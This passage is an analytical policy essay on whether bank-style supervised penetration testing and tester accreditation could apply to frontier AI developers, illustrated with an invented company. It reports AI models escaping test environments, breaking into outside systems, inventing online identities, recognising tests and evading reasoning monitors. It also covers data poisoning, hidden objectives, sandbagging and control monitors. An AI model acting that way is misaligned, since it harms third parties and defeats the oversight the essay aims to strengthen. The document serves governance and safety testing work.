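The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's comparison with banking, because the people inside the company would work for the government. It also resembles AISI with legal powers added, but is less like CBEST, which relies on private testers. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028.

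Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval, which would give them a strong reason to cooperate with the testers. This requirement would also make the evaluation something like a pass-or-fail test, which bank supervisors have avoided. A developer with billions of dollars at stake might show the testers as little as the law allowed.

Anthropic's draft would make it easier for new evaluators to enter the field, but nobody would have to check their competence first. The court requirement would protect developers from arbitrary decisions. It would also make many findings hard to act on, since an evaluator can show that a model's safeguards are weak without proving that a catastrophe is imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October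 2026). Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, the one that would override some state laws.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

### The closest match to a supervised private test

The table compares the arrangements that are already in force. The Transluce agreement stands for OpenAI's programme because its terms are the clearest.

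| Arrangement | Who orders the test | Who chooses the testers | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who sees the full report | Who can compel a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | Supervisors | Bank, from accredited companies | Bank | Supervisors and bank together | Bank; supervisors see it without sensitive details | Supervisors |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | Anthropic | Mainly METR's funders | METR, within the access Anthropic gives | METR and Anthropic | No outside body |
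| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Both agree it; OpenAI decides on further access | OpenAI and its foundation's safety committee | No outside body |
| AISI | AISI, with the developer's consent | AISI uses its own staff | UK government | AISI, within the access the developer gives | AISI | Nobody, through AISI |
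| EU code | Developer, under a commitment to the code | Developer | Developer, presumably | Developer and evaluator, within the code | Developer and evaluator; AI Office gets available findings | European Commission, under the AI Act |

The EU's arrangement comes closest to supervisor-directed private testing. The developer appoints private evaluators to do the work, and a public authority with legal powers receives evidence from the tests. The agreements with METR, Transluce and Apollo may well give evaluators better access than the code would, but if a developer ignores their findings, the evaluators' only recourse is to publish what they are allowed to. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

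The EU code still lacks most of the direction that a supervisor gives in CBEST or under DORA. The AI Office doesn't approve the evaluators or the scope before an evaluation starts, and no official challenges the evaluators' plan or attends weekly meetings. A developer could hire competent evaluators, give them an easy test and report the results accurately to the AI Office. The Commission could later appoint its own experts to run a harder test, but by then the model might already have millions of users.

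## Which premises of the bank model hold for AI

An outsider could test at least three things at an AI developer, and CBEST's arrangement suits some of them much better than others. Wrenfield, an invented example, trains a large AI model, sells access to it and uses it to write the company's own software.

- **Company security** is Wrenfield's ability to keep intruders out. They might want to copy the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone who has the weights can run the model.
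- **Misuse safeguards** stop customers from using the model to do harm. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, software that filters its answers, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts.
- **Model behaviour** is what the model does when nobody is attacking or misusing it. It might hide a failed task from the programmer who set it, or use a password without permission.

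Red teaming at AI companies mostly tests the model and its safeguards. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, criticise it for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting the people, software and decisions around them. It is also seldom secret, unlike a threat-led test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a 2023 US government definition that describes such testing as often taking place "in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". The two practices are still related, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised form of the older practice of cyber red teaming.

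### Proposals that come close

No published proposal appears to name CBEST or TIBER-EU as a model for overseeing AI developers. Several recommend parts of the same arrangement, so the full argument below is reconstructed from those parts and from the reasoning behind the bank schemes.

The closest proposal to the bank model is in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It proposes written standards for simulated attacks on AI companies, graded by the strength of the attacker. Red teams would need approval in advance and would carry out some attacks without the security team's knowledge. Companies would have deadlines for repairs, which testers would then check.

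Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI developers and governments. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, had independent reviewers look for signs of bias.

Gekker and colleagues differ from CBEST on who should carry out the attacks. They think that government teams with access to concrete intelligence can produce better assessments than commercial ones. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, would divide the work because few teams can do both parts well. Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' computer systems, and private companies would try to corrupt the models. Their programme would start with one or two volunteers. By the third year, it could become compulsory for developers that hold large federal contracts or that the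 government has designated as critical infrastructure.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care. The strictest of their four options for AI includes government penetration tests, with penalties for developers that don't comply.

Other proposals focus on the model. ZEW (2024), a German economic research institute, recommended red teaming as the basis for evaluating general-purpose models. In ZEW's announcement, co-author Dominik Rehse said the proposal could create a specialised market for independent testers. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) proposes that US defence and intelligence bodies test models for scheming (secretly pursuing aims their developers did not intend).

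### The argument in seven premises

All these proposals respond to a problem that the Bank of England also had in 2013. Brundage (2026) writes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading AI developers' safety and security claims are accurate. A supervisor could solve this problem in the way bank supervisors do if seven things were true:

1. The supervisor and the developer can name the harm in advance.
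2. Somebody has intelligence about the people who would attempt it.
3. The testers can keep the target unaware of the test.
4. They can work safely on live systems or realistic copies.
5. Private testers have the necessary skill and access.
6. The developer can repair what they find, and somebody can check the repair.
7. The supervisor can enforce the repair.

| Premise | Company security | Misuse safeguards | Model behaviour |
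|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named in advance | Holds | Mostly holds | Holds for some harms |
| Intelligence about attackers | Holds, with government help | Holds in part | No attacker to study, but some past incidents |
| Target unaware | Holds | Holds for staff | Doubtful |
| Safe testing | Holds, except for training runs | Holds, with harmless substitutes | Has failed several times |
| Skill and access | Holds, except for the strongest states | Holds | Depends on deep access |
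| Repair and checking | Holds | Holds in part | Weak for the model, better for the controls around it |
| Enforcement | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |

### Naming the harm and the attacker

Wrenfield's company security fits the first two premises almost as well as Thornbury's payments do. An intruder could copy the weights, tamper with the training data or shut down the service. Testers can attempt a harmless version of each, for example by copying a worthless file that Wrenfield keeps beside the weights, or by slipping marked documents into a copy of the training data. They wouldn't need many documents, because in research cited by Banerjee and Aarne, 250 malicious ones were enough to plant hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

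Real attackers are also on record. Gekker and colleagues mention a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Korean operatives who got American technology jobs under stolen identities. Banerjee and Aarne describe three sizes of attack. The smallest involves about ten professionals and up to $1 million, the next about 100 people and up to $10 million, and the largest 1,000 people and close to $1 billion over several years. Much of the intelligence about the largest attackers is secret, so a government would have to contribute it, as in CBEST.

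For misuse safeguards, the supervisor can list the kinds of help that no customer should get, such as detailed assistance with an attack on a power grid. Developers know a good deal about what their own customers try, but not what other developers' customers try, so an intelligence provider working for Wrenfield would miss attempts to misuse competitors' models unless those competitors shared their records. Gekker and colleagues recommend an information-sharing organisation like the one financial firms have.

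Flags are harder to set for model behaviour, because the model being tested is itself the source of the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation while looking for the answers. Anyone listing flags beforehand would probably not have included this.

A supervisor doesn't have to foresee every motive, however. It could agree with Wrenfield that the model may not use any system or password outside its assignment. Any breach would count as a captured flag, whatever led to it. TIBER-EU's "scenario-X" already allows for attacks that nobody has yet seen. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but it wouldn't catch a model that stayed within its permissions and deliberately gave its users poor advice.

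The incidents of 2026 also provide some of the missing intelligence about how models misbehave. Testers can base scenarios on them, although a new model may behave differently from the models in those incidents.

### Models that recognise a test

Wrenfield can keep a test secret from its security staff just as Thornbury can. Secrecy matters less for misuse safeguards because a filter gives the same result whether or not a test has been announced, though the people who investigate suspicious accounts may work harder if they expect one. Anthropic (2025) invited experienced testers to attack its safeguards in a programme that ran until 18 May that year. Such a programme can show whether testers get past a filter, and if they use ordinary customer accounts, it could also show whether the staff notice them.

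A model can recognise a test even if nobody leaks it, because the task itself may give it away. For example, a fictional company may be too tidy, or a password may be left in too obvious a place. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes its safety tests, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, according to the card as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

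If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will look safer than it is. But signs that it recognised the test don't prove that its behaviour changed. To find out, testers can give the model two versions of the same task, one as realistic as possible and one full of clues that the task is artificial. If the model behaves very differently in the two versions, the test's realism affects the result.

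Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In several of its 2026 incidents, Anthropic told its Claude models they were in a simulation when they had access to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that expects tests might therefore take risks in a real situation because it seems like an exercise.

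Tests of model behaviour can still be useful despite this problem. Testers can compare what the model did in a test with Wrenfield's records of its ordinary work. They can also plant a temptation in a genuine assignment, such as a password that opens only a decoy, which gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

Testers can also repeat a scenario thousands of times on an AI model, which they can't do at a bank. A particular attack can surprise Thornbury's defenders only once, but Wrenfield can start each run with a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of earlier runs. Testers can then calculate how often the model fails. If they saw no failures in 1,000 independent runs, they could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 0.3%. That would still allow up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar tasks, so a clean result is less reassuring for a model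 that millions of people use. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test, which is doubtful if it can recognize when it is being tested.

### Tests that reached real systems

Testers can attack most of Wrenfield's computer systems while they are in use, with the same precautions that banks take. Training runs are an exception. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attack on one could irreversibly corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars' worth of computing. They recommend attacking a replica instead but aren't confident that it would be realistic enough. CBEST accepts a similar loss of realism for destructive attacks.

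Testers who defeat misuse safeguards may obtain something harmful. They can reduce this risk by asking for a harmless substitute that the same safeguards should block.

Tests of what models can do on their own have been much less safe. Several went wrong in 2026, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* and other reports describe:

- **OpenAI's** models found an unknown flaw in the evaluation system, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.
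- **Anthropic's** models entered outside organisations' systems. In the first cases it disclosed, they were looking for a "flag" that was supposed to be on a fictional network. Two of the three affected organisations told Anthropic that they hadn't noticed, according to Fortune (2026).
- **Meta's** model reached the internet and exploited a weakness at another organisation because of a configuration mistake during a test by Irregular.
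- **A model under test at AISI** invented online identities to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept its code. The attempt failed, and nobody identified any real harm.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. It judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developer's protections against hacking to measure the model's full abilities, so its result doesn't show how an ordinary customer's model would behave.

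These accidents happened to developers, a private testing company and a government institute, so hiring a different kind of tester would not have been enough to prevent them. They also affected organisations, including Hugging Face, that had never agreed to a test. By contrast, if Thornbury's testers crash a server, the damage falls mainly on a bank that accepted the risk and on its customers. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar asked when the company's own rules require it to report such an incident to those affected and to the government. A supervisor would have to answer that question before ordering a test.

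Better engineering can remove much of the risk. Configuration mistakes contributed to the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and a second team could check for such mistakes before a test begins. The OpenAI case is more troubling because the models used a flaw nobody knew about. Testers of capable models should assume that the model may look for a way out of the test environment, and should physically disconnect that environment where they can.

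An isolated network is less realistic, which may make a test easier for the model to recognise. Testers of model behaviour therefore have to trade secrecy against safety far more than bank testers do. They could start by testing the most dangerous tasks in isolation, then test less dangerous ones in Wrenfield's real environment, where a person can stop the model before it affects anyone else.

### Permission and the Cathedral dispute

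Thornbury's testers have written permission for the systems they attack. In October 2026, Anthropic and a startup called Cathedral disagreed about a break-in carried out under much looser terms.

Cathedral, an AI security company founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into sensitive Anthropic systems through weaknesses in other companies' business software. The information they could reach included meeting transcripts, salaries and staff messages, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the researchers hadn't reached its model weights, according to a Chinese news report, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026).

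The researchers were working under Anthropic's bug bounty, a standing offer to reward outsiders who report security flaws. Anthropic instructs participants to use a special email address and label their traffic so that staff can recognise it. It accused Cathedral of not following all the rules, not fully disclosing what it had done inside the company's systems, and exaggerating the consequences for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

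Each side had something to gain from its version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic wants customers to trust it. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. According to 凤凰网, he said that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. His opinion supports the finding, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral had permission for every step.

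A test directed by a supervisor would have produced better evidence on that question. Both sides would have signed an agreed scope, the testers would have kept a log, and an official would have received regular updates. The official could have compared the log with Anthropic's statement that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

The dispute also shows why the scope shouldn't stop at a developer's own software. According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's software directly and failed. It later succeeded through suppliers, which CBEST tests often include. But Anthropic can't authorize an attack on a system that belongs to someone else. A supervisor would need the supplier's agreement, or would have to let the testers stop at the supplier's boundary and resume inside the developer with a leg-up.

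### Skill and access

Commercial testers can imitate most of the people who might attack Wrenfield's company security, but Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial service can fully simulate the best-resourced states. They suggest giving testers an insider's passwords, entry to the building or detailed knowledge of the systems, much like the leg-ups that banks provide.

Government specialists could carry out the few attacks that need secret methods. This would depart only modestly from CBEST if private testers still did the rest. Gekker and colleagues have an interest in expanding the market for elite tests, but their admission about commercial services is unfavorable to Irregular.

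Outside testers have already proved useful for misuse safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that British and American government testers had found security weaknesses, according to MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025). Because these testers were officials, the case is only indirect evidence about private testers. It is better evidence for the value of access. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the developers had volunteered to cooperate and provided deep access to their systems.

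Tests of model behaviour may need the deepest access. Banerjee and Aarne recommend examining a model's weights and internal calculations as well as its answers, because testers who can only question the model are unlikely to find hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted. Wrenfield's testers might therefore need a copy of the weights, its most valuable asset, while Thornbury's testers can do their work without a copy of the bank's.

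Every person with such access is another possible way in. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that outsiders had used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission, reportedly through the login of someone at a contractor that evaluated the company's models. An arrangement for evaluating the model had apparently exposed it, though Anthropic said there was no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor.

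The risk justifies controlling access but not refusing it. Testers can work on Wrenfield's equipment without being able to copy the weights, and lose their access when the test ends. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has drawn up a matrix of access types and their risks. A supervisor could use something similar to give testers only the access a particular scenario needs. Gekker and colleagues add that a company should not be able to veto what testers examine by citing its trade secrets.

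### Repair and enforcement

If testers reach Wrenfield's weights through a badly protected account, the company can change the account's settings and the testers can try again. Gekker and colleagues give example deadlines of two weeks for urgent weaknesses and four weeks for other serious ones.

Misuse safeguards are harder to repair completely. Wrenfield can block a request that got past its filter, but a user may get the same help by asking differently. The testers should therefore try new versions of the request as well as the original.

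A repair to model behaviour is even less certain. Wrenfield could retrain the model until it stopped using the planted password, but the model might have learned only to avoid that kind of password. Retraining could also change other behaviour that testers had already examined. For the retest, the supervisor would need scenarios that Wrenfield had not seen.

Changing the controls around the model is a more reliable repair. Wrenfield can remove permissions the model doesn't need, and have software or people stop suspicious actions. Researchers call this approach AI control, and it allows for the possibility that the developer can't fully trust the model. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* recommends testing such controls as well as the model's tendency to scheme. A test of the controls is much more like one of Thornbury's. The model plays the intruder, the monitors are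 the defenders, and the flag is an action the monitors should have stopped.

A model that recognises a control test may not try to get past the monitors. Testers could instruct it to try, as though it were an attacker. That would show whether the controls work against a model that tries, but not how often the model would try without instructions.

None of this obliges Wrenfield to make the repair, whereas bank supervisors can rely on the powers that come with licensing a bank. The strictest regime described by Mitch and colleagues would need a new law from Congress allowing an American regulator to demand a repair plan, raise penalties in stages and suspend operations. They rate this option highest for security and likely compliance, but expect it to cost developers the most.

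The EU has legal powers but few people to use them. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the AI Office began enforcement with 36 staff. CEPA, a policy research organisation, argues that Europe has the legal authority but no trusted body capable of evaluating sensitive models. The EU cybersecurity agency's tests may begin to fill that gap. Britain's AISI has the staff to test models but lacks the legal power to require it, although the government is considering compulsory testing before release.

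A supervisor could do more with a small staff by relying on private testers, as long as it kept enough experts to challenge them. It would also have to act quickly, because it can order Wrenfield to stop offering a model but can't recall stolen weights.

### A test of Wrenfield

Suppose a country has given an AI supervisor the power to order tests and restrict the use of models. The supervisor wants to know whether intruders could steal Wrenfield's newest model, and whether Wrenfield would notice if the model exceeded its permissions while writing software. The steps marked "new" have no real counterpart in banking.

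1. **Order.** The supervisor writes to Wrenfield and appoints two test managers. Wrenfield forms a control team of five people.
2. **Scope.** The two sides choose the storage of the weights and the monitoring of AI agents as the critical functions. One flag is a worthless file beside the weights. The other is a password that an agent has no permission to use and that opens only a decoy.
3. **Secrecy from the model (new).** Wrenfield's AI tools can read most of its internal documents. The control team therefore plans the test on computers that no Wrenfield model can reach, and keeps the scenarios out of the training data.
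4. **Contracts and permission.** Wrenfield hires one company to break into its systems and another to test the agents. Both work on Wrenfield's equipment. Two software suppliers agree to take part, while a third refuses and stays outside the scope.
5. **Intelligence.** A private provider describes the groups most likely to want the weights, and the government adds secret information. Another part of the report uses the incidents of 2026 to describe how agents have exceeded their permissions **(new)**.
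6. **Containment check (new).** Before any agent runs, a separate team tries to find a route from the test to outside systems. The supervisor approves an emergency stop and a plan for telling any outsider whom the test affects.
7. **Attack on the company.** After five weeks, the testers still have no way in, so the control team gives them an ordinary employee's account. They copy the worthless file three weeks later, and the defenders notice the following day.
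8. **Repeated agent tests (new).** Testers plant the password in 1,000 realistic programming tasks and in 1,000 that are obviously artificial. Agents use it 40 times in the realistic tasks and 10 times in the artificial ones. The monitors catch 30 of the 40.
9. **Reports and replay.** The testers and defenders compare their records. They find that the monitors missed the other ten breaches because the agents had spread their actions over several hours.
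10. **Remediation.** Wrenfield restricts the employee accounts within two weeks, and the testers confirm that their old route no longer works. It also gives agents passwords that expire after each task, and improves the monitors.
11. **Retest with unseen scenarios (new).** The test managers use tasks that they had held back from Wrenfield. If Wrenfield has retrained the model, they also repeat the earlier tests, because they are now dealing with a different model.

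The difference between 40 and 10 in step 8 is much too large to be chance, so the agents' behaviour probably depended on how realistic the tasks were. Testing with only the artificial tasks would have made the model look four times safer. Even the realistic figure might be too low if some agents recognised those tasks as tests too.

The ten missed breaches amount to 1% of the realistic tasks. If Wrenfield's agents performed 50,000 similar tasks a month, the monitors would miss about 500 breaches. The real number would probably be lower, since most programming tasks don't include a stray password.

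Suppose that agents attempt another 40 breaches in the retest and the monitors catch them all. The supervisor could be 95% confident only that the monitors miss fewer than about 7% of such breaches. Before lifting any restrictions, it could ask for several hundred more attempts, which Wrenfield could run within days. But Thornbury's supervisor would have to wait for the bank's next test to see whether its defenders had improved.

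## Whether testers of AI models could be accredited

An AI evaluator who finds no faults, like a bank tester who captures no flags, may simply lack skill. Accreditation could help a supervisor avoid such evaluators, but only if four conditions hold:

- Experts agree on the skills that the work requires.
- An examiner can find out who has those skills.
- Enough people and companies can pass.
- The accreditor is independent of the companies it judges.

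Bank testing does not fully meet these conditions, because qualified testers can be scarce and CREST's members elect its executive. AI evaluation is further from meeting them, except where the work resembles ordinary security testing.

### What an evaluator should know

For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, the practice of checking whether AI systems deserve trust and reporting the result. The interviewees agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience of managing risk, but not on how much of each is needed or how to apply it.

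Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common that disagreement is, but published research is unsettled too. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that over half of the documents it covered gave no explicit role to an auditor. In aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete a set training course.

A single qualification would also have to cover too many subjects. Someone who tests whether a model could help make a biological weapon needs to know biology, while someone looking for hidden aims needs to know how training shapes a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a basic certificate with separate endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.

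### Britain's decision to start with people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared three ways to raise the quality of outside assurance: certifying individuals, accrediting companies, and giving a quality mark to procedures such as a test for bias.

The government decided to start with individuals. It considered accrediting assurance companies premature because their services differ so much that one set of requirements would be unlikely to fit them all, and because few technical standards exist to judge them against. A quality mark for procedures could give the false impression that experts agree on them, and would make it harder for a company to improve its methods. Approval could also be slow. It took six months to a year on average under the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for security products.

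Some of these objections also apply to certifying people, since an examination has to treat certain methods as correct. The government seems to accept this, because it put off the certificate until a consortium had written a voluntary code of ethics, described the necessary skills and identified the information that assurance companies need. AI auditing could then be the first speciality to get a certificate.

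The consortium now exists, and *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, from BCS, the professional body for IT, lists the same preparatory tasks, so a certificate is probably not coming soon. BCS leads the work on creating a profession, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals and may gain members and examination fees if one is set up.

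The roadmap covers assurance in fields as different as recruitment and health care, and is meant to help a British industry grow. A supervisor of frontier developers would need a much narrower range of services, so the government's point about variety would matter less, but the lack of standards would matter just as much.

### CREST's accreditation for testing AI systems

CREST has moved faster on security testing, which is closer to its existing work. On 25 August 2026 it launched an accreditation called Security Testing of AI (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). It is for companies that test systems built on generative AI, unlike the July accreditation, which is for testers who use AI.

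Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* mentions three kinds of weakness that conventional testers may never have encountered. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. An attacker can also tamper with the documents a system looks up before it answers, or exploit flaws in the software that connects the model to other tools.

Suppose Wrenfield, the invented AI developer, sells an assistant that reads customers' email. A CREST-accredited company should be able to test whether a malicious email could make the assistant forward private files. Its accreditation wouldn't show that it could judge whether the model gives useful help with a biological weapon or hides failed tasks from users. CREST's scheme therefore covers the security of products built around a model and part of the work on misuse safeguards, but very little of the work on model behaviour.

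CREST could start here because its members already have many of the skills and success is easy to recognise, since an examiner can check whether the private files reached the attacker. When testers look for a hidden aim in a model, there is no such proof of success, so an examiner has to create a way to confirm it.

### An examination with a planted fault

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recommend proficiency tests for AI evaluators like those that forensic laboratories take, in which the examiner knows the right answer. Researchers can set such a test by training a model to have a particular flaw and conceal it, then asking candidates to find the flaw.

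Anthropic tried the idea in 2025, when Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that aim (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Four teams investigated the model without being told its aim, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

Four teams are too few to establish a pass rate. If each team had a 50% chance of succeeding, three or more would still succeed about 31% of the time. The same people could not try again because they now knew the answer.

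Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents' success depended largely on tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data, which an evaluator who can only chat with a model lacks. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so the percentages may overstate their ability.

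*AuditBench* suggests that access to a model's internals does not always help testers. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses each time. Tools for looking inside the model helped on average with the easiest group of models, but made the results slightly worse for models trained more strongly not to confess. The most successful tool, which needed no inside access, used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the model being examined to continue. It raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58%.

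Access to a model's internals is therefore worth little to an evaluator who can't use it well. The comparison didn't include searching the training data, so access to that data may still be as valuable as Anthropic found.

A bigger problem for an examiner is that the difficulty depends on how the researchers planted the fault. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest kind of model and 22.2% with the hardest, so candidates who received different kinds could not be compared fairly. If they all received the same model, one leaked answer would spoil the examination, and candidates in the CREST affair wrote down what they remembered. The examiner would therefore need a steady supply of new models of similar difficulty.

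### How hard to make it

A fair examination also needs models with nothing wrong with them, or a candidate could pass by accusing every model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, some of them harmless, and asked which were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability in tests. The harmless models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditors misjudged most of the models and did only a little better when they were allowed to train them.

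*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports the opposite result. An Anthropic researcher working with an automated agent judged all five models correctly within two hours, but nobody had trained the faulty ones to hide what they were doing. An examiner could make the test almost impossible or fairly easy, and would have to decide how difficult a test a competent evaluator should be able to pass.

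Five models are also too few to test a candidate reliably. A candidate who judges nine models in ten correctly would have a 59% chance of getting all five right. With 20 models and a pass mark of 16, the same candidate would pass about 96% of the time, while one who is right six times in ten would pass about 5% of the time. However, Taylor and colleagues allowed 160 hours of work for the first round on their five models. At that rate, 20 models would take four people four weeks.

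### What a pass would leave unproved

Examination candidates know that somebody has probably planted a fault for them to find, but an evaluator at Wrenfield doesn't know how many serious faults the model has, if any, or when to stop looking.

Natural faults may also differ from planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model deliberately trained to deceive auditors may instead be harder to catch than one that went wrong by accident. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a 60% success rate on planted faults can't be converted into a success rate on natural ones.

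Both studies used versions of Llama 3.3, which anyone can download. An independent examiner could test candidates on such a model without a developer's permission, but would learn less about how they handle a frontier model that may recognise the examination.

Failing a test with planted faults tells us more about an evaluator than passing it. An evaluator who repeatedly misses faults that others find shouldn't be judging Wrenfield's model, but finding them shows only that an evaluator meets a minimum standard.

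Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding such tests in evaluators' routine work where possible. Wrenfield's supervisor could include a doctored model among those it sends for evaluation, so that the evaluators wouldn't know when they were being examined. It could also use an old model with a natural fault that Wrenfield discovered later and never published. This would be closest to the real task, but the supervisor would have to rely on Wrenfield to reveal such faults.

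### Candidates and accreditors

The UK government counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and estimated that they employ 12,500 people. Companies that assess other firms' AI are a small part of this market, and presumably few of them could examine a frontier model. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators developers hire. Brundage and colleagues would enlarge the pool by training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills.

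An independent accreditor is harder to find. Groves and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about who should accredit, and Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions exist yet. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, has run a pilot for organisations that certify how companies manage AI. Such a certificate could show that Wrenfield has an orderly process for testing its models, but not that the tests would catch a dangerous model.

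Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A government would approve its standards, and people from outside both AI and auditing would have a strong voice on its board. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates for accreditation and could benefit from rules that suit established evaluators.

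In Britain, AISI could write the examinations, since it has experience with games in which testers look for planted faults, and it takes no fees from developers. But it also evaluates models, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that an accreditor shouldn't, because it would have a conflict of interest.

### Whether to wait

The strongest reason to delay accreditation is that testing methods are immature. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a new model about every two months. Brundage and colleagues note that traditional standards take years to update. An accreditor that required today's best method might therefore force evaluators to keep using it after models had learned to defeat it.

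Accreditation could also exclude newcomers. A small research group with a better way to detect hidden aims in models might not have the money or time to complete the process, and developers would then have less reason to give it access.

A certificate can also give people confidence they shouldn't have. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies with official US recognition gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on them. Kalkar and colleagues use the case to criticise letting companies choose and pay their assessors, but it also shows that official recognition doesn't make an assessment accurate.

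Without accreditation, however, developers decide which testers to trust. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. If Wrenfield hired a friendly but incompetent evaluator, a supervisor would have no agreed standard on which to base an objection. This will soon matter in Illinois, where a law requires large developers to have yearly audits by "competent" auditors from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law doesn't specify who designates those auditors.

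The arguments for delaying accreditation apply mainly to accrediting methods. A supervisor can already check whether an evaluator is financially independent, protects secrets, keeps proper records and reports what it couldn't test. Kalkar and colleagues would start with what an accreditor can verify now, limit each approval to a defined kind of work, and add approved methods as researchers validate them. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation take part in limited roles, which would let newcomers enter the field.

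A sensible compromise is for a supervisor to accept CREST's accreditation now for tests of Wrenfield's email assistant. For tests of model behaviour, it could keep a register of evaluators who meet the rules on independence and security, and publish their results on planted faults without setting a pass mark.

### Alternatives to accreditation

Supervisors could also change who chooses and pays evaluators, or judge evaluators by their work.

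| Arrangement | Developer's influence | Evidence of skill | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor assigns the evaluator | Much weaker | None | Needs a list of competent evaluators |
| Developers pay into a common fund | Weaker, if someone else chooses | None | Unreliable if voluntary |
| Several evaluators test one model | Weaker, if the developer doesn't choose them all | Some, from comparing results | More expense and more people with access |
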